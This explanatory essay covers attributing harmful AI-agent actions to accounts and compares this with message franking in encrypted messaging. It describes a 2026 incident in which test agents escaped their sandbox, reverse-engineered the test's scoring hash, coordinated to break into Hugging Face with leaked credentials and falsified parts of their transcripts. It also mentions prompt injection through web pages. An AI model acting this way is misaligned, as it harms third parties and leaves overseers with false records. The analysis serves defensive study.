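# Privacy-preserving abuse attribution for AI agents, and the lessons of encrypted messaging traceability

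## From a harmful agent action to the account behind it

Agent attribution means linking an AI agent's action to the session and account that produced it. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools that let it send messages, browse the web, call other services or run code. Many of the most capable agents depend on a model that a company, the vendor, hosts on its own servers. The vendor records each series of connected model calls, called a session, under a customer's account. Someone harmed by an agent can see what it did but not which account was behind it, and the vendor, which has the account records, can't see the harm. Privacy-preserving attribution is the attempt to link the harmful action to the account without exposing the sessions of the model's other users. Encrypted messaging services have argued over a closely related problem for about a decade.

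### The Hugging Face intrusion

For several days in July 2026, two companies each held one of the two halves. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker events, which the company had already sorted into a timeline. The company did not know which model had driven the attack. It could have been a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a vendor.

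The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been running them through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and they had escaped their isolated environment to look for material that would help them pass. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company found this out. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, but nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside hosting service, and they alerted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the breach. It told OpenAI that its investigation had also found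 OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same outside account. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

So the link came from a few distinctive strings that happened to appear in both companies' evidence, and it surfaced during a courtesy call about leaked passwords. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use the case to illustrate agent attribution, which they define as a distinct security problem. They point out that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor and ask it to intervene. OpenAI's records alone were not enough to make the link either. The agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and the alert that started OpenAI's inquiry came six days later, triggered by activity against OpenAI's own systems.

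Hugging Face was also better placed than most victims. Its later timeline covers about 17,600 actions, which the company rebuilt partly from logs it recovered from a third party's machine that the agent had used as a launchpad. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline at length. By contrast, the team behind the startup Parse learned only on September 11 that OpenAI agents had tried to use its product in June, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

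The case is easier than usual in one respect, because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator (the party that deploys the agent and holds the account), so there was no customer whose privacy had to be protected. Chocron and colleagues also concede that investigators can solve individual incidents by ordinary means, with platform records, financial trails and legal process. Their concern is that there will be too many incidents to investigate manually. They cite a Gartner projection that 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% a year earlier, and a 263% rise in reported software vulnerabilities between 2020 and 2025. The forecast is reasonable, but neither figure counts harmful agent incidents, and nobody has yet measured the overload it predicts.

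### What each party can see

Chocron and colleagues describe the split as an "observability gap". The table sets out who stands on which side of it.

| Party | What it can observe | What stays out of its view |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party: whoever suffers or observes the harm | Messages, phone calls, network traffic, changes to its own systems | The vendor, the session and the account |
| Requesting authority: a body with the right to ask a vendor for attribution, such as the police or a platform's abuse team | The agent's outward behaviour, including its replies when the authority interacts with it | The model calls and the account |
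| Vendor | The input, output, time, session and account of each model call | The agent's tools and outside actions, and any rewriting of text before it reaches the model |
| Operator | Potentially both sides | Often, harm it never thought to look for |

The operator could link the action to the account immediately, but a malicious operator will not, and a careless one may not know that anything has happened. Most proposals therefore go through the vendor. They don't work when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, because there is no vendor and no outside company holds a record of the session. On July 16 Hugging Face could not tell whether there was a vendor to ask.

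### Four questions and four answers

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin writes that attributing a hack can mean tracing it to a machine, to the human at the keyboard or to the party ultimately responsible, and that which of these matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. For AI agents, it helps to ask separately which model, which session, which account and which person was involved.

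In the Hugging Face case, the four differ. Two models took part, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Hugging Face would have known whom to contact from that alone. Looking for a single responsible session would have made little sense. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged notes on an improvised message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. One agent would post credentials it had found, and others would use them.

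The agents used credentials that real Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, 14 of them in a single dataset, so an investigator who followed the account names would have reached people whose only mistake was the leak. The same thing can happen on the vendor's side if a thief runs an agent on someone else's account. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended. The company was responsible for the deployment, but no individual had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

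A vendor that finds a match can respond in four ways, which reveal quite different amounts of information. It can say only whether one of its sessions was involved. It can act on the account by warning the operator, slowing the agent down or suspending it, and tell outsiders little or nothing. It can hand over the account holder's identity, normally through legal process. Or it can release the prompts and responses from the session.

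Someone receiving a stream of harassing messages mostly needs the agent to stop, and action against the account achieves that without disclosing the account holder's name, but a court needs the name. The content of the agent's session reveals the most and is sometimes the only evidence that settles what happened. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which allowed them to judge that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal answer keys. Similar transcripts of a customer's session could also contain business documents, medical questions or third parties' messages.

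### The cryptographic vocabulary

Several proposals try to give a narrow answer by technical means, using a small set of tools. One is the hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Finding two texts with the same value is infeasible in practice, and a tiny edit changes the value completely. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the value for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A hash does not hide a text that people can guess. If a message can only be "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and compare the results with the message's hash.

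A keyed hash, or message authentication code, mixes in a secret key, so only those who hold the key can produce or check the value. A bank and its branch that share a key can tag the instruction "pay 100", and the tag will no longer match if someone changes the instruction to "pay 900" in transit. The protection fails if outsiders can reproduce the computation. ExploitGym used a keyed hash to generate the "flags" that prove a successful break-in, and Wijk and colleagues report that the agents reverse-engineered it within hours and could then produce the flag for any of their tasks.

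A commitment fixes a message now and leaves the opening of it for later. Suppose Ann wants to put a forecast of "rain" on record without showing it. She picks a long random number r and publishes

c = H(r ‖ "rain"),

the hash of the number and the word joined together. Because r is unpredictable, nobody can find the word by guessing. When Ann later discloses r and "rain", anyone can recompute c, and she has no way to pretend that she had written "sun".

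Ann can digitally sign "I owe Ben 10" with a private key that only she holds. Anybody can check the signature with her public key, so Ben can take it to court. If she used a keyed hash instead, the resulting tag would convince Ben, since he knows he didn't make it himself, but it would not convince a judge, because Ben holds the same key and could have made it. Deniability means that the recipient can be sure who sent a message but can't prove it to a third party. Designers of private messaging have often wanted this property because they think a private conversation should not leave behind evidence that anyone can pass around. Attribution, however, needs proof that convinces a third party. Message franking attempts a compromise by letting a recipient prove to the platform what an encrypted message said and who sent it.

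End-to-end encryption makes the compromise necessary. Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021), in *Outside Looking In*, define a service as end-to-end encrypted if only the sender and the authorised recipients know the keys. When Ann sends Ben "meet at six" through such an app, the company's servers carry an encrypted message that the company cannot read.

### How agents differ from messages

Unlike an encrypted messaging provider, an AI vendor ordinarily receives the prompt in readable form, and Chocron and colleagues assume that it also keeps a log for a limited time. (Some customers have zero data retention, a promise that the vendor will not keep prompts and responses after processing a request.) The vendor therefore often has the evidence already, and the hard part is limiting how much of it the vendor searches. It is technically able to search every session it has stored, so any limit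 has to come from law, company policy or a system deliberately designed to restrict searches.

An AI vendor also has less control over the endpoints than a messaging company does. A messaging company writes the app on both phones, and the recipient's app can check each incoming message and reject one that lacks a valid tag. With an AI agent, the operator's software sits between the model and the outside world. It can strip a tag from the model's output before anyone else sees it, and it can paraphrase, translate or drop incoming text before the model reads it. Even if no one is trying to evade tracing, the text that reaches the affected party may look nothing like the text in the vendor's log. The agents in the Hugging Face attack split and encrypted many of their payloads, and Hugging Face had to decipher them before it could see what they did.

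Agent abuse also differs from message abuse in intent. The sender of an abusive message has generally chosen to send it, though some people forward things thoughtlessly, whereas an agent can do harm that its operator never wanted. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a customer-retention agent that discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates into harassment, and of a browsing agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page and starts leaking data. In the second example, the operator is arguably a victim too. Operators who didn't intend the harm have no reason to hide from attribution and may be grateful for the warning, so methods that a determined criminal could defeat may still be worth having. The simplest version of the canary protocol, in which an authority plants a distinctive string where the agent will read it and the vendor searches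 its logs for that string, relies on the operator having no reason to hide.

### Five positions, and how to judge them

Views on what vendors and messaging services should be able to do fall into five broad positions:

- Verify only what a recipient or affected party reports, so that the company can check one message or action and learns nothing about the rest.
- Trace everything to its source, by making every message or agent carry information that leads back to whoever started it.
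- Keep records, and search them when an authorised body asks.
- Scan all content automatically, but release only a signal when something matches.
- Build no standing means of identification, and rely on case-by-case investigation and better defences.

The last of these has a precedent from the wider internet. In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau (2011) argued against proposals to redesign the network so that every packet of data would link to a person, because they saw the theft of data from corporate and government sites by attackers in other jurisdictions as the most serious national-security threat.

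An attribution method should identify the right session and account, though the stolen credentials at Hugging Face show that a correct match can still point to the wrong person. It should disclose little about sessions unrelated to the harm. It should also resist both evasion by the guilty and forgery by anyone who wants to frame someone. A vendor's own logs may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Finally, reuse of the method should be limited, because a tool that can find the account behind a break-in could also find the account behind an agent that read a leaked document.

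The remaining test is whether people whom the system wrongly accuses have recourse. Kamara and colleagues cite figures from content moderation that give a sense of the scale. In two quarters of 2019, Facebook removed 4.8 billion pieces of content; users appealed fewer than 1% of the removals, and Facebook restored 10.1 million pieces on appeal. Recourse also conflicts with catching people who are trying to get away. Chocron and colleagues want the vendor to keep each attribution request secret from the operator, which makes sense if the operator is a criminal who would otherwise shut the agent down and disappear. But an innocent operator who never hears of the request cannot contest the match.

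## Verify only what a recipient reports: message franking

Under the narrowest of the five positions, a messaging company learns what an encrypted message said only if someone who received it chooses to report it. A report alone proves nothing, because the company never saw the message. Ben could type a threat into the report form and claim that Ann had sent it. Message franking lets the company detect such false reports. As each encrypted message passes through its servers, the company stamps it without being able to read it, much as a post office franks a sealed envelope. If Ben later reports the message, the company can use the stamp to check whether Ann's account sent that exact text.

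Facebook introduced franking in 2016 for Secret Conversations, an optional end-to-end encrypted mode in its Messenger app. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, the company said it wanted to be about as confident in a reported secret message as in one stored in readable form on its servers.

### The case for leaving it to the recipient

Anyone who receives an encrypted message can already show it to other people. Ben, for example, could show a police officer his phone. Franking adds only a way to check that he hasn't made the message up. Kamara and colleagues conclude that it is consistent with the promise of end-to-end encryption, since one of the original participants chooses to reveal the message. *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (2023), a survey of the field, argues similarly that the server receives no new information until someone at one of the "ends"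 acts.

Messages that nobody reports stay as private as they would be without franking, because the stamp reveals nothing about the text. The company doesn't build a tool for searching messages, so no government can order it to point that tool at something else. A thief who stole the secret key behind the stamps could fake reports but still couldn't read anyone's messages. There is also nothing like a scanner's false-positive rate. The company checks one message that a person has complained about, and the arithmetic either matches or it doesn't. (Someone still has to decide whether the message breaks the rules.)

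Franking also gives recipients some protection. A person who receives unsolicited child sexual abuse material and reports it might come under suspicion for having it. Kamara and colleagues note that franking lets that person show they received the material and were not its source.

This privacy covers only the content of messages. Facebook still knew who sent each secret message, to whom and when, and it left delivery and read receipts outside the end-to-end encryption.

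### Facebook's scheme, step by step

Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) describes the method. The method uses HMAC, a standard way to build a keyed hash, both to commit Ann to her message and to make Facebook's stamp. When Ann sends Ben a threat, the following happens.

1. Ann's app picks a random 256-bit number N, adds it to the message and packs the result into a single string M. It then computes a commitment, T = HMAC(N, M).
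2. The app encrypts M for Ben and sends it to Facebook with T alongside. N travels inside the encrypted part, where Facebook can't see it, and Ann's app destroys its other copies.
3. Facebook computes the stamp, R = HMAC(K, T ‖ context). K is a secret key that only Facebook holds, and the context includes the sender, the recipient and the time. Facebook forwards the encrypted message, T and R to Ben.
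4. Ben's app decrypts the message, finds N inside it and recomputes T. If the result doesn't match, the app discards the message without displaying it. Otherwise it shows Ben the message and stores M, N, T, R and the context.
5. If Ben reports the message, his app sends Facebook M, N, R and the context.
6. Facebook recomputes T from N and M, and then R from K, T and the context. If its answer equals the R that Ben submitted, the report is genuine.

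Facebook does not have to keep a record of each message, because Ben's phone stores the evidence and Facebook needs only K to check it. According to the white paper, the app also waits a short while after a disappearing message vanishes from the screen before deleting the text, so that the recipient can still report it.

Suppose Ann denies having sent the threat. Ben's M and N produce T, and R shows that Facebook received T from Ann's account at a particular time. To support her denial, Ann would need a different message that produces the same T, which would require finding a collision in SHA-256, the underlying hash function. If she had attached a false T to the threat, Ben's app would have discarded the message before he saw it. Ben can therefore report any text message that reaches his screen.

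Suppose Ann wrote "see you at six" and Ben wants to report that she wrote "I'll hurt you at six". He can easily choose a new N and compute a T for the invented text. But he has no R that ties the new T to Ann's account, and he can't compute one without K. His only other option is to find an invented message that gives the same T as the real one, which again requires a collision.

Outsiders can't check any of this. If Ben gives everything on his phone to a newspaper, T shows only that someone who knew N and M computed it, and Ben knows both. R would connect the message to Ann, but to anyone without K it looks like a random number. Facebook calls this property third-party deniability. It depends on K staying secret, and it doesn't protect Ann from Facebook, as *SoK* points out. It also wouldn't help her much if Facebook confirmed the report to a court, because a judge may well believe the company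 without checking the mathematics.

Facebook's white paper says the company sees a message only if a participant voluntarily reports it, but the calculation doesn't check whether Ben agreed to the report. Police who had unlocked his phone and extracted the stored values would have everything a report contains, and could ask Facebook to verify it. Whether a report requires Ben's consent depends on the app and on Facebook's policy about whose reports it accepts.

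*On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) goes further and calls franking "secure traceability cloaked in the veneer of abuse reporting". This is right about the last step, since a report identifies the account that sent the message to Ben, but it overstates what franking reveals about earlier steps. If Ann was forwarding something, the stamp identifies Ann, and Facebook learns nothing about who wrote it. Tracing a forwarded message back to its author requires an additional mechanism.

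### Committing encryption

Facebook's white paper gave only an informal argument for the scheme's security. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart published the first formal analysis in 2017. They pointed out that standard definitions of secure encryption assume the attacker doesn't have the key, but in abuse reporting the attacker is the sender or the recipient, who both have it. Ann may try to send Ben something he can't report, or Ben may try to frame Ann, and either can choose keys and encrypted data however they like.

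Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart therefore defined a new kind of encryption, which they called compactly committing, in which a short piece of the encrypted message also serves as a commitment to its contents. It has to meet two requirements beyond ordinary secrecy and protection against tampering:

- **Receiver binding:** nobody can find two different messages that both pass the check against the same commitment. This stops Ben from framing Ann.
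- **Sender binding:** if the recipient's app accepts a message, a report of that message will pass the check. This stops Ann from sending an unreportable threat.

A scheme can satisfy receiver binding but not sender binding. The 2017 analysis describes a natural way to speed up Facebook's scheme that has this flaw. The faster version keeps messages secret, prevents tampering and stops Ben from inventing messages, but it lets Ann send abuse that Facebook will refuse to verify.

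The analysis also shows that the reliability of a report depends on exactly what the recipient discloses. Secret Conversations encrypts each message with one key, then uses another to compute a keyed hash of the encrypted data. Handing over both keys wouldn't prove what a message said, because Ben could report the real hash key, so that the hash still matched, with a different encryption key, so that the same encrypted data decrypted to something else. If he has to hand over the single secret from which the app derives both keys, this forgery fails because he can't change one key without changing the other.

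Facebook could have used that approach and omitted T. The underlying encryption protocol never reuses a message key, so disclosing one key would not endanger any other message. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart suspected that Facebook was uncomfortable with a design that sent it decryption keys, even harmlessly. The separate commitment requires one more cryptographic pass over each message, which makes encryption and decryption about 1.5 times slower, though this hardly matters for a line of text. They concluded that the text scheme meets both requirements under standard assumptions.

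### The invisible salamander

The extra work does matter for photos and videos, so Facebook treated them differently. It encrypted each attachment with AES-GCM, a fast and widely used method, and stored the encrypted file on its servers. Ann's app then sent Ben a short franked message containing the file's identifier, its decryption key and a hash of the encrypted file. Franking the key and the hash seemed enough to tie the message to one specific picture.

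Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Message Franking*, first presented in 2018, showed that it did not. AES-GCM doesn't commit to its contents, and a sender can build one encrypted file that decrypts correctly to two different pictures under two different keys. The reason is that AES-GCM detects tampering with a tag that is essentially a sum. Each block of the encrypted file is multiplied by a power of a number H, which depends on the key, and the results are added together with a mask. To make one tag valid under two keys, the sender leaves a single block x free and solves

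A₁ + x·H₁ᵉ = A₂ + x·H₂ᵉ, which gives x = (A₁ + A₂) / (H₁ᵉ + H₂ᵉ).

Here A₁ and A₂ collect the terms that the sender has already fixed, and e depends on the position of the free block. (Addition and subtraction are the same operation in AES-GCM's arithmetic.) An unoptimised program solved the equation in about 45 seconds. Making both results display as proper images took longer, because the opening bytes had to suit two file formats at once. Only about one starting value in four billion works, and the researchers' desktop processor took roughly three hours to find one.

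In the attack, Ann uploads one file and sends Ben two franked messages that point to it. The key in the first message decrypts the file to a picture of a kitten, and the key in the second decrypts it to the abusive picture. Ben sees both and reports the conversation. Facebook's server verifies both messages but treats the second as a duplicate because it refers to the same stored file. Only the kitten goes into the report, so the moderator never learns that Ben received the other picture. The researchers demonstrated this with a photograph of a salamander as the "abusive" image, since Facebook's engineers called secret messages salamanders.

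Facebook paid a bug bounty and changed its server to stop merging attachments this way. It kept AES-GCM, mainly because replacing it would have meant updating the Messenger apps. Dodis and colleagues warned that a later change to the apps or the server could reintroduce the vulnerability, and recommended using committing encryption for attachments as well. They also proved that no committing scheme can match AES-GCM's speed profile, and designed one that needs just one pass of SHA-256.

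The 2017 proof was still correct, but it covered only text messages. The attack exploited both the way attachments had been added and ordinary server code for removing duplicates. So a proof that the franking calculation is sound does not show that a moderator will see what the recipient saw.

### Services that hide the sender

Facebook can put Ann's name into the context because it knows that she sent the message. Some services, such as Signal, try not to learn who sent a message. Signal's sealed sender feature hides the sender's identity from its own servers, so Signal could not produce a stamp like Facebook's.

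Asymmetric message franking, which cryptographers introduced in 2019, moves the job to Ann's app. The app produces a signature from Ann's private key and the public keys of Ben and a moderator. Ben's app checks the signature when the message arrives, and the moderator can check it if Ben reports the message. Unlike an ordinary digital signature, the signature proves nothing to anyone else, because Ben can make a fake that looks genuine to everyone except the moderator.

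This arrangement also lets an organisation other than the messaging company act as moderator. But the apps have to do public-key calculations, which are slower than hashing, and someone has to vouch that a given public key belongs to Ann. A report also reveals to the moderator an identity that the service had deliberately hidden from itself. Kamara and colleagues warn that newer variants of franking could break the end-to-end guarantee, and they ask any service that uses franking to disclose exactly which properties it provides.

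### Proving a whole conversation

A single message often doesn't give enough context to judge whether it is abusive. Suppose Ann asks Ben how the comedy club was, then writes that her grandmother has died, and Ben replies "Hilarious!" The reply is innocent if he was answering the question, but cruel if he had read the second message. Ann could also make an innocent reply look cruel by reporting the news of the death and the reply but not the question.

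Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) point out in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* that companies already ask for surrounding messages when a user reports abuse, although ordinary franking verifies each message separately. The timestamps in Facebook's stamps show when each message reached the server, but not whether Ben's phone had received Ann's second message before he replied, and a moderator still can't tell if Ann has left something out.

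An earlier proposal by Chen and Fischlin had each app state which messages it had seen, but a modified app can give false information. Ben could receive both of Ann's messages and then label his reply as if only the first had arrived. Ann would see a mocking reply on her screen, but her report would make it look as if her second message and his reply had crossed in transit.

In Namavari and Ristenpart's scheme, the platform does the counting instead. It counts the messages each person in a conversation has sent and received, keeping the two counts separate. Whenever someone sends or receives a message, the platform raises the relevant count and issues a receipt containing the message's commitment and that person's current counts, protected by a keyed hash. Both people get a copy. In the example, the receipt for Ben's reply shows "1 sent, 2 received" if the news of the death had reached him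 and "1 sent, 1 received" if it hadn't. If Ann omits her question, the receipt for her second message still shows "2 sent", so the moderator knows that an earlier message is missing.

People can also use the receipts to report messages they sent themselves. Under ordinary franking, Ann can prove what Ben sent her but not what she sent Ben, because she might have sent him something that his app couldn't read. In the new design, Ben's app acknowledges each valid message, and the platform's receipt for that acknowledgement shows that his app could read it. Ann can then report the message without Ben's cooperation. She can also withhold the text of particular messages and still show where they fell in the conversation.

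Even if an attacker controls both apps, the probability of getting a false transcript accepted is provably no greater than the probability of forging the platform's keyed hash plus the probability of breaking the commitment. The proof assumes that the platform records the order of events honestly.

The drawbacks are mostly practical. The platform has to maintain four counts for every two-person conversation, and two per member for a group, which is awkward for a service that spreads its traffic over many servers. Namavari and Ristenpart offer a version in which the apps store the counts, but it relies on honest users to report anyone who reuses an old one. Ben can also obstruct Ann if his app receives a message and refuses to acknowledge it, because she then can't include it in a report. Her app can notice this and end the conversation, but she can't prove to a moderator that Ben did it.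 How to give her that proof is an open problem, as is how best to display the resulting graph of messages and gaps to moderators.

More context also means more disclosure. *SoK: Content Moderation Schemes in End-to-End Encrypted Systems* (2022) notes that a report can expose the victim's private information along with the abuse. Some designs limit this by letting the victim reveal only part of the conversation. The more Ann leaves out, the less evidence the moderator has, although with transcript franking the moderator can at least see that something is missing and ask for it.

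### What messaging services use

Messenger is the clearest example of franking in use, but Facebook wrote its white paper for Secret Conversations, an opt-in feature. In *Building end-to-end security for Messenger* (2023), Meta announced that it was starting to encrypt personal chats end to end by default, and it published new technical papers on the protocol and on the storage of message history. The change made verified reporting relevant to far more conversations, but it also means the older white paper can no longer be relied on for the details of how Messenger works.

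WhatsApp users can report messages too, but it's less clear whether WhatsApp verifies the reports cryptographically. *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* said in 2021 only that WhatsApp "probably" used franking. A later hint comes from a copy of Baileys, WhiskeySockets' unofficial programming library for WhatsApp. In November 2025, a developer added code to the copy that generates a "message reporting token" for eligible messages, to match another unofficial client. The name would fit a franking commitment, but code on the sending side can't show what WhatsApp's servers do with the token, or whether they reject a report that doesn't match it.

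Other encrypted services offer no verified reporting at all, as Kamara and colleagues observe. That could change if franking becomes part of a common standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on More Instant Messaging Interoperability, or MIMI. Its aim is to let people on different encrypted messaging services talk to each other. The IETF's *MIMI+MLS Protocol* (2026) includes a franking scheme modelled on Facebook's. One company, the hub, hosts each conversation, and the calculations are nearly the same as before:

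franking tag = HMAC(salt, message data)

server frank = HMAC(hub key, franking tag ‖ sender, room and time)

The salt is a random number inside the encrypted message and does the job of N. MIMI differs from Facebook's scheme because a message may pass through several companies, some of which may be dishonest. MIMI's end-to-end encryption protects the franking tag against tampering, so the sender's own provider can't alter it. Facebook's scheme didn't protect T this way. The hub also signs its stamp and the accompanying details with a private key, and the recipient's app checks the signature. In Facebook's scheme, Ben can't check R and trusts Facebook to have computed it properly. That is reasonable when Facebook also judges the report, but in MIMI a third company could corrupt the stamp on its way to Ben and make his report fail.

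The signature probably weakens deniability a little. It covers the sender, the room and the time, and anyone with the hub's public key can check it, so a recipient could show outsiders that a certain account sent something to a certain room, and when. The text stays deniable because only the hub can connect it to the stamp. MIMI also allows senders to use pseudonyms with the hub. A verified report about such a sender leads to a pseudonym, which someone else may have to link to a person.

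MIMI's franking is still unfinished. Barnes, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) published the sixth numbered revision of the same document, in full *More Instant Messaging Interoperability (MIMI) using HTTPS and MLS*, as a working draft on April 25, due to expire on October 27 unless a new version replaced it. They have not yet settled on a list of abuse categories for the report form. The franking scheme has also struggled to get expert review. Mahy (2025), in *MIMI WG requests CFRG review of MIMI franking mechanism*, asked the Crypto Forum Research Group that March to review it, the third such request in under three months. Given what happened with Facebook's attachments, it seems well worth waiting for a review before companies adopt the scheme.

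### Abuse that nobody reports

Franking makes reports trustworthy, but it still depends on recipients to make them. Someone being threatened may be too frightened to report it. A child may not recognise grooming, and a victim of fraud may not find out until the money has gone. When two people trade child sexual abuse material, both want the exchange to stay secret, and the child in the images is not part of the conversation.

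How serious this is depends on how much abuse companies find through reports. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (2022) surveyed about a dozen online services with billions of users between them. More of the services used abuse reporting than used automated scanning of content or analysis of metadata, such as who contacts whom and how often. The services strongly agreed that automated scanning was the most useful way to find child sexual abuse imagery, but rated it much lower for other kinds of abuse. Pfefferkorn also found that their reporting tools didn't consistently cover the kinds of abuse their users might encounter.

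The survey reports the opinions of a small number of companies about their own tools. It didn't measure how much abuse each method caught or test whether cryptographic verification made reports more useful. Still, the pattern is what one would expect. Harassment has a recipient who dislikes it and can explain why, whereas a scanner may not be able to tell a threat from a joke between friends. Software can easily match known abuse images, and the people exchanging them have strong reasons not to report them. The objection that some abuse has no unwilling recipient is therefore very strong for child sexual abuse material and much weaker for harassment.

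Defenders of franking can reply that only one person needs to report a message. If each of 200 people in a group had an independent 1% chance of reporting an abusive message, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This is somewhat reassuring, because harmful material spreads fastest in large groups. But the 1% assumption fails for a group that admits only people who want the material, because each member's chance of reporting it may be close to zero. If an undercover officer joined such a group, the platform could verify the officer's report as it would any other recipient's.

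## Checking a reported agent action: tags, signatures and ledgers

Suppose Ben gets an email that reads "Pay by Friday or your employer sees the photos" and suspects that an AI agent wrote it. Under the report-only position, Ben would send the email to the vendor, which would check that one text and learn nothing about other people's sessions. A vendor with readable logs could search them for the email, but it would have to keep everyone's conversations. A design modelled on message franking would try to check the email without keeping any conversations.

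### A stored tag for every output

The following design is an illustration and doesn't describe any vendor's actual system. The vendor holds a secret key K. Whenever the model produces an output M, the vendor computes

tag = HMAC(K, M),

stores the tag next to the session number and deletes the text. When Ben reports the email, the vendor computes the tag for his text and looks it up. If the tag is in the table, the vendor knows the session and therefore the account. It can then tell Ben yes or no, suspend the account, or wait for a court order before it names anyone. If the tag isn't there, the vendor has learned only what Ben chose to send. (Ben may have to ask several vendors, because nothing in the email identifies the model.)

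The tags need little storage. Each takes 32 bytes, so a vendor that handles a billion calls a day would add 32 GB a day, or about 1 TB over 30 days. An 8-byte session number for each call would add a quarter to that, and the whole table would still fit on one ordinary hard drive.

Facebook can leave the evidence on Ben's phone instead of keeping a table, but an AI vendor can't count on the operator's software to pass that evidence on.

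### Where the match fails

If the operator's software changes "Friday" to "friday", the tag changes completely and the vendor finds no match. Mail programs also change the tag when they wrap lines or add a signature. The vendor could ignore capitals, spaces and punctuation, and tag each sentence separately so that one surviving sentence would be enough for a match. With 20 sentences per output, the table would grow to about 19 TB, which is still affordable. But many sessions produce sentences such as "Thank you for your patience", so Ben's report might match thousands of innocent accounts. Paraphrasing the email with a second model would also defeat the check entirely.

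Guessing is a more serious problem. Because every tag uses the same key, anyone who holds K and the table can test a sentence against all 30 billion rows with one calculation and learn whether any session produced it. A government could give the vendor a political slogan and demand the accounts whose sessions had written it. The design therefore loses one of franking's main advantages, because it creates a tool for searching messages. Customers who had paid for zero data retention could reasonably object, even though the vendor keeps no text.

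The vendor can prevent this by picking a fresh random number N for each output, storing HMAC(N, M), and deleting N after sending it with the output. Nobody can then test guesses against the table. But Ben needs N to make his report, and the operator can strip it. A blackmailer would, and an honest operator's email tool might drop N because nobody programmed it to pass N on. So the vendor must choose between a table it can search by guessing and a tag that works only if the operator cooperates.

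Even a perfect match proves only that the model produced the words in a particular session. The operator may have deleted the draft without sending it. A moderation agent that quotes a threat in a report to its manager would also produce a match, at least if the vendor tags individual sentences. Tool use makes it even harder to connect the model's output to the reported action, because the model may output a command while the affected party sees only the resulting network traffic.

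Someone could also plant a match by getting an agent to repeat text. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, point out that a prompt such as "copy:" followed by some text makes a model reproduce that text almost every time. If Ann runs an agent that answers her email, Ben could send it a threat and ask it to repeat the wording for confirmation. The vendor's table would then contain the threat under Ann's account. Storing the time of each output would help if Ben claimed to have received the threat before the agent produced it, but not if he planted it before reporting it.

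### When recipients can insist on a tag

Messenger can discard any message that lacks a valid tag because every sender uses Facebook's app. An email provider can't do the same for AI-written mail, because most of its users' messages come from people, who have no tag to attach, and an agent's operator can always pretend to be a person.

A recipient that controls access and expects agents, such as an online marketplace's programming interface or a trading venue, could realistically refuse any request without a valid tag. The tag would have to cover the request itself, because otherwise an operator could attach the tag from a harmless output to a harmful order. This rule would shut out agents that run on open-weight models, unless someone other than a vendor could issue their tags.

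Tags that only the vendor can check also reduce privacy, because the marketplace has to contact the vendor about every request, and the vendor learns where its customers' agents go. A digital signature avoids this because the marketplace can check it with the vendor's public key, without contacting the vendor.

### Signed responses and signed records

In the simplest version, the vendor attaches a short signed statement to each response, giving the model's name, the time, and hashes of the prompt and output. With Ed25519, a common signature method, each signature is 64 bytes and signing takes a small fraction of a millisecond on an ordinary processor. The signature proves that the vendor's system returned this output at this time. It covers only that model call, not what the agent's tools did afterwards.

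A signed record of the whole session could fill that gap. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format that covers prompts, responses, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. The recording software signs the record when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and its second version came out on August 31, 2026.

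Such a record could show that the agent called an email tool with the threat as its input and that the tool reported success, which is much closer to proof of sending than a matching output. But the draft warns that a valid signature shows who signed a record and doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. Nobody can detect changes made before signing, and an agent that controls its own recording can leave things out or make them up. The OpenAI agents that falsified parts of their transcripts show that this can happen. The draft has a separate field for the recording software so that a reader can judge whether that software was independent of the agent.

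The signer can also disown a record later by claiming that someone stole the key. To prevent this, Birkholz and colleagues suggest registering records with a transparency service, which keeps a log that it can only add to and issues a receipt for each entry. The receipt proves that the record existed at a certain time.

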